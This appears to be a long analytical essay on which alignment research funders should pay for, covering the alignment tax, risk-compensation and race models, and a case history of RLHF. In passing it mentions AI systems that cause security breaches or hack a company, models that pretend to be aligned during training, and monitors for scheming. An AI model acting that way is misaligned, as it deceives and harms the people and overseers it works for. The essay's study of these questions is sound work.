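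The same commercial pressure affects founders with good intentions. In one of Hobbhahn's examples, a company starts by selling safety tests to AI labs, the labs also ask for capability tests and training environments, and these turn out to be more profitable. He worries about his own motivated reasoning, since a founder can nearly always argue that extra revenue will help safety later. A reader considering building monitors worried that better ones might simply make AI more reliable and lead businesses to deploy more of it. The reply from Apollo's side was that monitors might well do this but were unlikely to advance the most capable models.

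Hobbhahn has a stake in this argument. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation with a product arm and money from investors. To keep commercial pressure from overriding its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who may put the mission first, and appointed Daniel Kokotajlo to it. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring product called Watcher and a plan to use what the company learns from customers in its published research. Hobbhahn's argument calls for this arrangement, but it is too early to know whether lessons from customers' coding agents will help with scheming.

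There is some money in the field. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which is on Hobbhahn's list and develops tools for working out why models behave as they do. OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire several times over the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. This fits Hobbhahn's view that commercial demand comes after an accident, and Goodfire had tools to offer because it had started work before the breaches.

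Hobbhahn suggests six months of funding for researchers who can't tell whether their project belongs in a company. The funding would turn into shares if they start a business and into a donation if they don't. A foundation that paid for something industry would have built anyway would then at least own part of the business.

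## How the sign and size of the tax change a result's value

Both tests fit into one formula for the value of a piece of alignment research:

value = B × (p1 − p0)

B, the benefit, is how much the method reduces risk if it is in use when it matters. p1 is the chance that it will be in use then if somebody does the research, and p0 is the chance if nobody does. Asking whether industry would build the method anyway is asking about p0, while p1 covers whether anyone will use it.

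In the earlier example of a two-year head start, p1 was 1 and p0 was 0.72, the chance that the company's own version would arrive in time.

Here are three imaginary methods. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the benefit is in arbitrary units.

| | Alignment tax | Benefit (B) | p1 | p0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | negative (profitable) | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Method B | 1% | 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 |
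| Method C | 40% | 50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |

Companies will almost certainly use Method A, but they would probably have used it without the research. Method C protects five times as well, but almost nobody would adopt it. Method B does best because a willing developer gives up very little by using it, yet no company would make money by inventing it. With these numbers, a funder should prefer a small positive tax to a negative one, so the most profitable methods are not always the best to fund.

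### What would change the order

Fairly small changes to the numbers reverse the ranking. Suppose Method A is just as profitable but nobody in industry has noticed it, so p0 is 0.3. Its value rises to 6.5, well above Method B's. Method A is worth more than Method B whenever p0 is below 0.55.

AE Studio, answering a reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax*, thought it very likely that more methods of this kind remain undiscovered. That may be true, but a funder has to pay for the search before knowing whether it will succeed. If the search has a one-in-five chance of success, p1 is only 0.43 and the value drops to 1.3.

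When research improves a method that companies would have adopted in a weaker form, its value is p1 times the benefit of the improved version minus p0 times the benefit of the ordinary version. If the research makes Method A 30% more protective, its value is 0.95 × 13 − 0.90 × 10, or 3.35. That is nearly seven times its value without the improvement, although the research barely changes whether companies use the method.

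Method B's lead also depends on p0 being low. If a safety team inside a frontier lab is already working on the same idea, p0 might be 0.55, and the method's value would fall to 0.5. A low tax makes a method attractive to the lab's own researchers too, so a funder can't assume p0 is low just because the method earns nothing.

A law requiring Method C might raise its chance of use from 1% to 8%, which would make it as valuable as Method B. Few people could say confidently whether such a chance is 1% or 8%, so any ranking that includes very protective, very expensive methods depends heavily on a number that is close to a guess.

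The formula also leaves out what the research costs. If the work on Method B costs ten times as much as the work on Method A, Method A gives slightly more value per dollar.

### Estimating what industry would do

Profitable methods can have quite different values of p0, because the company that would pay for a fix isn't always the one that gains from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The supplier first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each agency then bargains over its fee, chooses how much extra training to do itself and decides how much to sell. More training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns.

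In this model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees give it only part of the gain from its training. So industry will probably fix a fault that each agency can train away itself. If only the supplier can fix the fault, p0 could be low even though the industry as a whole would profit from the fix.

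Tsoy's results cover lower-impact errors and exclude catastrophic risks. He also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. His results therefore help with something like Method A but hardly at all with Method C.

Another rough guide to p0 is whether a safety property improves by itself as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined chat models' results on 12 capability tests into one score and measured how closely their results on safety tests correlated with it. For two common tests of how well a model's answers match people's preferences, the correlations were 62% and 79%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the preference tests measured capability about as well as an ordinary capability test does. Companies will probably improve such a property without a foundation's help.

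The companies with the most capable models may also do the most alignment training, which would produce a correlation too. But Ren and colleagues found a 64% correlation on one of the preference tests even among base models, which haven't had that training, so capability itself probably explains much of the result. Their approach works for testable properties. It is less informative about any particular technique, and a low correlation doesn't prove that a safety test measures anything important.

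### How much a developer will give up

To estimate p1, a funder needs some idea of how developers choose between safety measures. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, described a simple model in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). The model assumes that a developer has a limited safety budget. Someone who wants more safety can invent techniques that use the budget better or get the developer to increase it. These options are close to Christiano's two ways of dealing with the alignment tax.

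The model fits what Shlegeris calls a "rushed reasonable developer". This developer shares the values and beliefs of the person who wants safety, but it has to hurry, perhaps because a competitor it considers dangerous is only a year behind. Better techniques help such a developer. Pressing it to sacrifice more makes less sense, since it has already weighed the danger of its own AI against the danger of being overtaken. Capability research may increase its safety budget, because further progress is worth less to a developer that is already progressing quickly. Shlegeris expects this effect to be weaker in practice because discoveries spread to rivals through products, new employees, conversations at parties and hacking.

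The model can also fit a developer that cares much less about the risks, as long as people who do care have some influence over it. Shlegeris calls this situation "limited political will". In his clearest example, valuable employees can threaten to quit. The developer agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the employees choose the ones that give the most safety for the money. They can increase the budget by persuading more colleagues to join them, or by finding evidence that convinces the developer the risk is real.

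Suppose these employees can get the developer to accept a 5% loss of usefulness. Method B offers 10 units of benefit for a 1% tax, while Method C offers only 1.25 units for each 1%, so they ask for Method B. Raising that 5% budget to 25% wouldn't be enough for Method C, and neither would halving its tax from 40% to 20%, but the two changes together would be enough. A research grant that halves Method C's tax could therefore be worth nothing or a great deal, depending on how the budget changes.

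Leike described a similar threshold in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If AI systems could find a permanent solution to alignment, a heavy tax on those systems would make little difference unless it raised the total cost of the search above what people could fund in time.

In practice, nobody knows what developers' budgets will be when the method is needed, so p1 falls gradually as the tax rises instead of dropping at a sharp threshold. Cotton-Barratt expects coordination to be relatively easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, and expects a tax of 1,000 times to need "some very serious coordination". He also points out that safety comes in degrees. A developer that rejects the full version of Method C might accept a weaker version with a tax of 5%.

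Customers may also disagree about whether there is a tax. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that a constraint can reduce some capabilities without affecting others, and that constraints are often what makes an AI system economically valuable. If Method C made a model much worse at improvising, a games company might refuse to buy the model while a bank preferred it. The tax would then be positive in the games market and negative in banking, and p1 would differ greatly between them.

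### When outsiders do the pushing

Cost predicts adoption much less well when the pressure for safety comes from regulators, poorly informed staff or the public. The developer then wants to satisfy those people as cheaply as possible, and what satisfies them may do little to reduce the risk. Shlegeris gives several examples. If employees with unconsidered opinions complain, the company will do whatever calms them at the lowest cost. External risk assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience, so the company will concentrate on the same things. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance, partly according to what an inspector could verify, and company lobbyists may then get those measures changed.

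A law that limited the yearly risk of an AI takeover would avoid this problem, because companies could meet the limit in the most efficient way. Shlegeris thinks such a law is implausible. He expects companies to run risks of around 10% or 20% a year, and he thinks a government that believed this would take much more drastic action. If a company's assessment put its risk below the legal limit, he would almost certainly think the assessment was wrong.

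Under this kind of pressure, a measure with a 10% tax that voters understand and inspectors can check may be more likely to be adopted than one with a 1% tax that only specialists can follow. The size of the tax still matters, but Shlegeris thinks it might be less than half of what determines political feasibility. For these cases he suggests rating each measure by how much effort it would take to get companies to adopt it. The alternative is to increase a company's general motivation to reduce risk and then try to keep the company from directing that motivation into safety theatre.

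The reason for adoption can also affect the benefit. A company that installs a safeguard to please an inspector has little reason to make it work well, so outside pressure could both raise p1 and lower B. Shlegeris therefore gives extra weight to techniques that work even if the company isn't sincere about them. He still thinks a few people inside AI companies could reduce risk by implementing techniques that require little from the company, but he has become less keen on that plan and more interested in getting companies to make bigger sacrifices.

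### Paying the tax only where it matters

Method C's 40% tax assumes that the developer applies the method to everything. Ozzie Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive treatment for the riskiest tasks. In Gooen's example, 0.1% of a system's actions each cost 100 times as much as usual, so the total cost is 0.999 + 0.1 = 1.099 times the original, a tax of about 10%. Gooen concluded that research on methods that multiply costs by 10 or even 100 might be highly valuable.

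If a developer used Method C on only 1% of its computation, the overall tax would be 0.4%, lower than Method B's. Suppose this kept 80% of the benefit and raised p1 to 0.5, but also raised p0 to 0.1 because other people might now develop the method too. Method C would then be worth 16, four times as much as Method B.

The saving depends on how precisely developers can identify the dangerous actions. If they can only narrow these down to 1% of all actions, making that 1% a hundred times as expensive adds a 99% tax, so the system costs nearly twice as much to run. The dangerous actions may also be unusually long. Gooen's examples of critical tasks include developing and deploying frontier models and moving a major company's database. If such tasks are 0.1% of the actions but 2% of the computation, the same hundredfold increase adds a 198% tax.

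Gooen thinks that some critical tasks are fairly obvious, and that companies could redesign their work so that the rest go through a few trusted people or AI agents. Companies already do this with money by letting only a few trusted employees use the bank account and having everyone else send them requests. He also suggests that certain decisions in AI development could be reserved for expensive, carefully vetted AI agents, perhaps with government approval.

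The bank comparison works because nobody can empty the account without access to it. An AI system that slightly spoiled thousands of ordinary research results could do serious harm without needing comparable access. Gooen accepts that his proposal fails if risk is spread too widely across tasks, but he doesn't expect it to be if people make a decent effort to contain it.

A tax concentrated on suspicious cases already works where the danger is easier to recognise. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that stop people from using its models for help with dangerous tasks such as making chemical weapons. The first version increased compute by 23.7%. The new version runs a small check on every exchange, reusing calculations the model has already made, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more compute. This reduced the increase to about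 1%. During a month of use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the original.

This is good evidence that research can turn a large tax into a small one without reducing protection. But Anthropic was looking for conversations about known subjects and had plenty of attempted attacks to test on, unlike anyone trying to catch scheming.

### How much one more method adds

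A method's benefit depends on what developers already use. Suppose their existing methods fail in 10% of dangerous situations, and a new method would also fail in 10% of them. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of them, so the new method removes 90% of the remaining risk. If the existing and new methods always fail together, the new method removes none of it.

Low-tax methods may be especially likely to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques by the conditions in which each might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or an AI that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Three low-tax techniques shared almost all of these weaknesses: RLHF, a version of RLHF in which an AI system gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger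 model. All three fit into the training process that companies already use. This keeps their tax low, but it also means that they rely on the same assumptions, including that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

The two techniques with a high tax had fewer weaknesses, and mostly different ones. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. The other is iterated amplification, in which people break difficult tasks into easier ones and train AI systems on the results. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for either, and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

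If Dung and Mai are right, another low-tax variation on RLHF could have a benefit close to zero, while Method C's benefit of 50 could be too low. But they call their analysis "highly exploratory", and it rests on their own judgements about techniques, some of which nobody has tried on a leading model. They also count developers' unwillingness to accept the tax as one of the seven possible failures. p1 already includes that failure, so including it in B as well would count it twice in the formula.

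Techniques with a low tax don't always have the usual weaknesses. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai rate its tax as low or moderate, and it avoids three of the five technical weaknesses they attribute to RLHF. They think it would cover nearly all the failures they considered if developers could combine it with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

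The sign of the tax helps a funder estimate p1 and p0, but by itself it gives no information about B. A profitable method might prevent a catastrophe or only stop a chatbot from insulting people, and a developer might respond to either by taking more risks.

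## Models of how developers respond to safety research

The formula value = B × (p1 − p0) treats a method's benefit, B, as fixed. But a new method can lead a developer to do less safety work of its own (crowding out) or to release something more dangerous (risk compensation). Either response reduces B, and a strong enough response could make it negative.

### Crowding out

Suppose a foundation pays for a new test for deceptive models that no company would have developed, so p0 is zero. A company that adopts the test might still move half of its testers to product work, and B has to include that loss.

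*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post, assumes that a company pays for safety work until another dollar spent on safety would earn no more than another dollar spent on capability. Suppose a company reaches that point at $100 million of testing. If outsiders do $10 million of the same testing and publish the results, the company can spend $90 million and the total will still be $100 million. The company would probably spend most of the $10 million it saves on moving faster.

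This is the extreme case, because the outside work replaces the company's own exactly. A tool that made the company's testers twice as productive might instead lead it to hire more of them. A company can't cut back on work it was never going to do, so crowding out is a smaller problem for research on dangers that cost companies nothing today, and it is the biggest problem for profitable methods. The post doesn't attribute many bad grants so far to crowding out, possibly because companies used to have little commercial reason to work on extinction risks. It argues that companies have had much more reason since the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI hacked a company.

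Crowding out can also happen more slowly. The same post compares safety effort to a thermostat: visible failures lead companies and governments to do more about safety, failures become rarer, and the effort falls again. Outside work that prevents a visible failure may therefore replace work that the failure would have prompted. The post also suggests that companies shouldn't install some safeguards against misaligned AI until AI is capable of taking over without them. That would be reckless, because somebody would have to recognise the right moment and have the safeguards ready by then, and the post expresses uncertainty about how long installing them takes.

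### Risk compensation by one developer

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, worked out when an AI developer would similarly offset safety work by taking more risk. In his model, people outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, how capable its AI is and how widely the AI is deployed. The developer has no rivals and does no safety work itself, so crowding out can't occur.

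The AI either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe. The probability of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

With no AI, C is 0 and survival is certain. Doubling both C and S leaves the probability unchanged. The developer gets nothing in a catastrophe and C + k if people survive, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than the catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to maximise

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

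Increasing C raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps increasing C until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, even a little AI isn't worth the danger, so the developer chooses C = 0.

The table takes k = 1, first with no limit on C and then with a limit of 2.

| Safety work (S) | C, no limit | Survival | C, limit of 2 | Survival |
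|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.78 |

With no limit, more safety work always makes survival less likely once the developer starts to deploy AI. When S rises from 2 to 4, the developer triples C from 1 to 3, and the probability of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. If C had stayed at 1, the probability would have risen to 0.78.

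Safety work backfires in this model only if k is positive. A developer with k = 0 thinks life without AI is as bad as extinction, and the probability of survival is 0.37 however much safety work outsiders do. If k is negative, safety work helps. Trammell considers a positive k more typical. Such a developer would rather have no AI than very dangerous AI, and safety work leads it to give up the safe option of having none. In his example, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes.

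The limit on C produces the recovery in the last column. Survival falls until S = 3, where the developer reaches the limit. After that, the developer gains nothing from taking more risk, so all further safety work raises survival. But doubling S from 2 to 4 leaves survival unchanged, so a funder who stopped there would have paid for an AI that was more capable but no safer. According to Trammell, air travel has passed its low point, because flying recklessly would now save passengers only a few minutes.

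A developer's response also depends on the shape of the survival curve. Dividing C by S means that safety work lets a developer multiply its capability without adding risk, which encourages it to build more capable models. By contrast, a method that made next month's model much safer but did nothing for a far more powerful one would give the developer less reason to build the powerful one. All else equal, Trammell recommends work of this kind, and work that developers would take a long time to exploit.

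A reader objected that developers weren't holding back much for safety, so they had little restraint to abandon. In the model, such a developer is already at the limit. Trammell agreed that this was mostly true in 2024, but saw a good chance that it would change once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The reader also pointed out that a lot of technical safety work helps people agree on how dangerous AI is, which could restrain the most optimistic developer.

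In this model, the developer always gains from safety work, even as survival becomes less likely. With no limit on C, its expected payoff rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.2 at S = 2 and 1.9 at S = 4. For someone who values life without AI at 10 instead of 1, the expected payoff falls from 10 to 6.7 and then 6.1 over the same values of S. The two could therefore disagree about whether the research was a good idea even if they agreed on every fact about the technology.

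Risk compensation is a particular concern with profitable methods because the extra risk may be the source of the profit. For example, a bank might let AI agents make payments because a new training method has made them more reliable. The extra sales give the method a negative alignment tax and are also an increase in C.

The outcome is worse still if the developer overestimates its safety. If it believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − k, and at S = 2 and k = 1 the probability of survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. Advertising a modest safety improvement as a breakthrough could therefore do more harm than the improvement does good.

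Trammell expects risk compensation to be only partial in most cases. When researchers have measured the effect of safety improvements, they have usually found some benefit, and even a developer that will eventually take more risk needs time to do it.

### Developers in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety gains to improve performance rather than reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which a safety breakthrough lets companies release better-performing systems at the same risk, and competition pushes them to do so. This can cancel the breakthrough's entire safety benefit. It can also leave the world in more danger than before, but only under two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

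In this model, safety improvements always reduce risk when companies are already getting as much performance as they can afford, as they do at the limit in Trammell's model. Careless companies are the most likely to be in that position. This supports the case for cheap methods, since the careless companies that adopt them have the least restraint to give up.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the alignment tax itself into a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, and a disaster costs every developer something. The two uses of computing power work like this, with a and b as constants:

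performance = b × (computing for performance)^β

safety = a × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is negative, higher-performing systems are safer. Jensen and colleagues think this may happen where only safe systems sell, as with self-driving cars.

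Suppose computing becomes cheaper and a developer uses four times as much for both safety and performance. If α and β are both 0.5, its performance doubles. With θ at 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 93%, but with θ at 2 it falls to 82%. Cheaper computing makes disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies when identical developers choose how much computing to buy and how to divide it.

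The same equations show when a profitable alignment method would reduce safety overall. If the method improves performance by 10% with no extra computing and θ is 2, the better performance alone divides the odds of safety by 1.1², or 1.21. The method has to make safety computing at least 21% more productive to offset this. An ordinary benchmark could show a negative alignment tax whether or not the method meets that threshold.

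A funder could try to avoid the problem by helping only the most careful developer. In this model, a huge subsidy to one developer works because its rivals can't keep up, which lets it concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can backfire, even if the favoured developer is somewhat more careful than its rivals, because they may cut corners to stay in the race. Giving one lab exclusive use of a profitable method might have a similar effect. The benefit of a huge subsidy also depends on developers wanting performance only as a way to win.

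An older race model leads to a much more hopeful conclusion. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman created the model, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. Each developer's speed is its capability minus its safety effort, and the fastest wins. When all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader can use its lead to be safer and still win. If the same level of safety takes half the effort, the leader can be twice as safe with the same lead. The winner goes no faster than before, so the whole gain goes into safety.

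Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a result between these extremes. In his main scenario, three labs race for 18 months to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during the race. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster and the labs didn't speed up, the chance would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain.

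One likely reason for the smaller response is that the labs in Gan's model have little speed left to gain. At their starting point, moving another 1% of computing into capability research brings the finish forward by only about three days. Limiting research speed at every lab has a much larger effect, stretching the race to 69 months and thereby cutting the chance of catastrophe to 6%. An agreement too weak to limit speed, such as one that only audits safety, leaves each lab with as much reason to speed up as before.

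### A tax that rises with capability

A method can also lose its benefit because the technology changes around it. Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions plot how much people need to have spent on safety by the time they have spent a given amount on capability. Here is an invented example:

| Total spent on capability | Safety spending needed | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
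| 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

A free method that does everything needed at the first level saves 1 unit of spending, but it may contribute nothing to the 300 units needed at the second. RLHF, for example, could work well today and fail once people can't judge the answers. Between the two levels, developers spend 900 more units on capability and need 299 more for safety, so about a quarter of all new spending has to go to safety. If capability jumps suddenly, Cotton-Barratt thinks almost all new work might have to be on safety for a while.

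He expects a peak because developers at first have to discover how to make a technology safe as well as apply what they discover. Later, they only have to apply it. In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), he guesses that the tax for AI will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI will probably be doing much of the research itself by then, and the tax will rise if it gets good at capability research before it gets good at safety research.

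A profitable method may therefore bring the peak closer without helping anyone get past it, if developers put the profits into capability. But some safety research can begin only once sufficiently capable systems exist, so a funder can't always prepare for the peak by starting early. No one knows how high the peak is, either. Cotton-Barratt suggests drawing a separate curve for each level of risk, and for AI the curves may be far apart, so a 10% tax could add a great deal of safety or very little.

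### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take the worry about risk compensation further and argue that safety work may make a disaster worse by delaying it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. With it she will get higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so a bystander shouldn't give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises.

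1. AI is certain to have a safety failure, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful, in expectation, at the time of its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Together these claims imply that people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument doesn't cover all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments.

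The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Cappelen and colleagues defend it on the grounds that every safeguard depends on fallible people and machines, and that near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, takes precision. This makes failure likely, but likely failure isn't enough for the argument. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of a failure with a harm of 10, and safety work changes this to a 50% chance of a failure with a harm of 15. The expected harm falls from 9 to 7.5, even though the failure would be worse. People might also decide to stop climbing at some height, much like the limit on C in Trammell's model.

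Another reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack much bigger. They answer that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. With their numbers, making each later attack just half a percentage point less likely would save about 2,150 lives on average, slightly more than the village's population. So the reply works only if people would learn almost nothing from an early disaster.

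Cappelen and colleagues partly accept the best reply. Suppose someone fixes handles to the rock face instead of providing chalk. The climber is less likely to fall, and if she does, she can grab a handle to slow herself down. She may climb higher and still expect a less serious injury, and they concede that this "could be a great idea". Safety work can therefore be worthwhile even if some failure is certain, as long as it also limits the damage.

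A training method could make AI more reliable in everyday work but have no effect in an emergency. Access controls are more likely to help in an emergency because they restrict what a misaligned AI can reach. Customers pay mainly for everyday reliability, so a funder should probably take extra care to check whether a profitable method would also work in an emergency.

### What evidence could add to the models

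A model without data can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and one consistent example is enough to disprove the claim that safer technology always makes people safer. Such a model can also help identify what a funder needs to find out, such as whether worries about safety are holding a developer back, but it can't show how strongly a developer will respond. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving their equations for many sets of numbers, none of them measured at a real company. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's scenario and chose several other inputs himself.

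There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

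Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in unsafe choices between players facing a maximum risk of 60% and those facing 90%. If players had compensated strongly for risk, the 60% group should have made more unsafe choices. Players' general attitudes to risk also didn't predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their preregistered predictions failed.

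The results suggest that pressure from a rival may matter more than the exact level of danger, which fits the race models better than Trammell's single-developer model. But the players risked only their own winnings in a short game, whereas an AI company can spend months studying a risk it shares with everyone else. A better test would compare how quickly companies release more powerful models before and after a safety improvement. Even that could miss the effect, since companies may take years to offset the added safety with more powerful models.

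## A case history: reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the best-documented case of an alignment method that became profitable. Researchers at OpenAI who were worried about advanced AI developed it, and the company used it to build ChatGPT. One of the method's inventors has publicly argued with his critics about whether the work did more good than harm.

### How the method works

RLHF trains a language model in three steps.

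1. People compare answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people made.
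3. The original model practises against the reward model. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise it may find strange answers that score well but that no person would like.

Developers use the reward model in place of human judges, so they can score far more answers than anyone could read. In an early demonstration, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

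A simpler alternative to RLHF is supervised training, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Developers can also have people rate the model's own answers and then train it to imitate the highest-rated ones. Much of the dispute over RLHF is about how good products would have been if developers had used these methods instead.

### From safety research to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says he first wrote about the subject in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they judged well. He also expected problems, because people can't always tell whether an action is good and an AI might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He was interested in possible remedies, such as iterated amplification. But before 2017, most machine-learning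 researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it later.

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting with computer-generated judgements. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people, and the project went surprisingly well. An attempt with a language model that year looked less promising. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined in mid-2017, then built a larger team that completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, and its next paper brought the method close to commercial use. Ryan Lowe led the work of applying it to OpenAI's products, which produced InstructGPT.

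John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the last stage to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. He had worked on a system that answered questions by browsing the web, and found that people always wanted to ask follow-up questions. So his team built a conversational assistant on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI released the assistant as ChatGPT that November.

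### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence two months later. He thought somebody was certain to develop RLHF eventually, and that doing it early let researchers start on harder problems. It is hard to interest people in how a method will fail before anyone has built it, especially while models have more obvious faults. Several more ambitious proposals, including debate, also need a reward model trained on expensive human judgements, so the early work supplied components and experience for them.

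RLHF also dealt with real faults, since models trained only to continue internet text often don't try to do what the user wants. But Christiano didn't count every improvement to RLHF as alignment research. He wanted researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure, such as a model that gives wrong answers when people can't easily check them.

The obvious drawback of RLHF was that more useful AI attracts more investment, which brings dangerous AI closer. Christiano thought this effect was small. He argued that supervised training worked nearly as well, that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious faults, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves by the time it mattered much to profits. He compared holding back such research to opposing a better tax code in order to keep taxes painful, so that the public resists new ones. Holding it back might not gain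 much time, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly once they realized their mistake.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. (Three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.) By this estimate, he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten.

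Christiano thought the most convincing objection to his work's impact was that researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches better suited to small models. Most of the research that built on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but had underestimated the necessary scale by a factor of about 100.

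This concession considerably weakens Christiano's defence. The head start was valuable mainly because it would let the next stage begin, but much of that stage had to wait for bigger models anyway. Researchers did gain practical experience in the meantime, a smaller benefit than the one he had been aiming for.

### The $10 billion reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied to Christiano's post that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed a bottleneck to selling language models. He added that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

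Habryka also doubted that anyone else would have done the same work soon. Nearly two and a half years had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training. He didn't count Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once thought RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would have been working on it. The argument that industry would do profitable work anyway relies on the same assumption. If Habryka was right about the other labs, companies overlooked a very profitable method for years, much as stuhlmueller's essay on alignment windfalls would predict. But that would also make the researchers who developed RLHF responsible for more of its commercial consequences.

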